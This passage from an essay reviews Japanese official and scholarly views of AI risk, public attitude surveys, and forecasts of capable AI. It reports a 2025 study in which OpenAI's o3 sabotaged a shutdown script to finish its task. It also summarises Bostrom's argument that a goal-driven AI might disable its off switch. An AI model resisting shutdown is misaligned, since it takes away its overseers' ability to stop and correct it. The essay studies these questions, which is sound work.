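Japanese official bodies have mostly treated AI as a tool. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, made acceptance the aim in the title of its (2025) *生成AIを受容・活用する社会の実現に向けて* (Towards a Society That Accepts and Uses Generative AI). The council wanted the development of generative AI to become a national strategy, and called failing to understand and use the technology a national risk. Most of the dangers it described come from false answers or from people misusing AI, such as by faking videos or leaking secrets.

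In a few lines, the council went further and warned that an AI with a goal breaks it down into steps, one of which might be to disable its own off switch. Developers can install guards against this but can hardly foresee every case. This is Bostrom's argument, repeated in an official recommendation, though the council gave it far less space than copyright. The council also excluded self-driving cars, medical robots and military uses, which made up a good part of what Kobayashi had written about.

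In May 2025 the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the country's first general law on AI, three months after Matsuo's study group had called for legislation. Its full name describes it as a law to promote the research, development and use of the technology. It created a headquarters under the prime minister and allows the government to investigate harmful cases and advise companies, but it contains no fines. It lists crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as misuses. These provisions suggest that the government probably did not fear losing control of AI.

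### Are the Japanese friendlier to robots?

The Science Council supported its optimism with a familiar claim, that the Japanese feel close to AI and robots and have relatively little resistance to living with them. It gave references but no figures. Research on robots gives this claim little support. Bartneck and colleagues (2007) gave 467 people in seven countries a questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots. The Americans were the least negative, and the Japanese, to the researchers' surprise, were not especially positive. MacDorman and colleagues (2009) compared staff at a Japanese and an American university, using direct questions and tests of how quickly people link words and images. The Japanese had more experience of robots, but both groups linked pleasant things more readily with humans than with robots, and weapons more readily with robots than with humans. Both studies used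 small samples that do not represent whole countries.

Larger surveys about AI give the claim more support. In 2020 the Pew Research Center found that 65 per cent of people in Japan thought the development of AI had been good for society, compared with 47 per cent in the United States and a median of 53 per cent across 20 places. But the figure was 69 per cent in South Korea and 72 per cent in Singapore, so Japan doesn't stand out among the richer countries in its region. In a 2023 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 23 per cent of Japanese respondents said that AI products made them nervous, compared with 63 per cent of American respondents and an average of 52 per cent across 31 countries.

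Some of Japan's low anxiety about AI may have come from lack of experience with it rather than affection for it. The communications ministry's survey for fiscal 2023 found that only 9.1 per cent of people in Japan had ever used generative AI, compared with 46.3 per cent in the United States.

### Can AI have aims of its own?

Nishigaki holds that machines by definition cannot have purposes of their own. In 2015, Matsuo thought they could not unless somebody created artificial life. Kurihara thinks that engineers can give a machine a broad goal and let it work out the smaller ones, and he wants the broad goal to stay fixed. In *AIネットワーク化の本質と将来* (The Nature and Future of AI Networking), Makoto Nagao, a pioneer of machine translation at Kyoto University, said that AI gets its purposes from its designers, but he still warned that powerful systems with conflicting purposes might overrun the world.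 Kobayashi hardly needed to settle the question, because the car in Florida killed its driver without having any purpose of its own.

In 2025 Palisade Research, an American safety group, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and warned it partway through that the computer would shut down. The model sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then looked at similar cases and found that the resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutting down took priority over finishing the task. This suggests that the model resisted in order to finish its task, not to preserve itself. Matsuo seems to have been right that such a machine has no survival instinct, but wrong to think that this settled the matter, since the model resisted shutdown without one.

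### Too capable, or flawed?

Sakuma, a doctoral student at the University of Tokyo and a director of Japan's AI Governance Association, wrote about the stories people tell about AI and asked whether the trouble with AI is that it is too good or that it is flawed. Most of the Japanese stories are about flaws, including the Science Council's concern about false answers and Kobayashi's example of cars. The fear of losing jobs is about AI being too good, since AI has to be able to do the work to replace people.

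But several of the better arguments don't fit either half. A more accurate machine would only make Kobayashi's doctor more willing to defer to it. In Kurihara's flash crash, no program is faulty or especially clever. Bostrom's machine is both very capable and badly specified.

### How near is very capable AI?

Between 2015 and 2018, forecasts for AI differed widely. Kurzweil expected AI to reach human level by 2029. Matsuo expected machines to understand language around 2025 and to gain knowledge from what they read around 2030. Kobayashi's timescale was decades at least. He and Matsuo's committee both quoted Andrew Ng's remark about Mars. Nishigaki thought that machines would never surpass human intelligence in the sense Kurzweil meant.

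AI became able to handle language sooner than Matsuo had predicted. His committee had also said that nobody knew how to build self-improving AI, which matters more to the argument about danger. METR, an independent American organization that tests AI systems, examined internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, November 2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

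This evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Well-specified tasks also suit AI best. Human researchers still take part, so the AI is not quite the machine described in the 2016 article, which improves itself and escapes human control. But AI is now speeding up the development of better AI, which the committee had no reason to expect soon.

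The finding counts most against the views of the committee and Kobayashi, who both treated very capable AI as too remote to worry about. It fits better with Kurzweil's prediction of 2029, though a faster pace at one laboratory doesn't confirm that date. It hardly affects Nishigaki's objection, which was never about timing. Kurihara wanted people to learn to trust autonomous AI gradually, starting with easy problems and moving on to hard ones as it proved itself. For him, a faster pace mainly means that such AI arrives sooner and people have fewer years for this.
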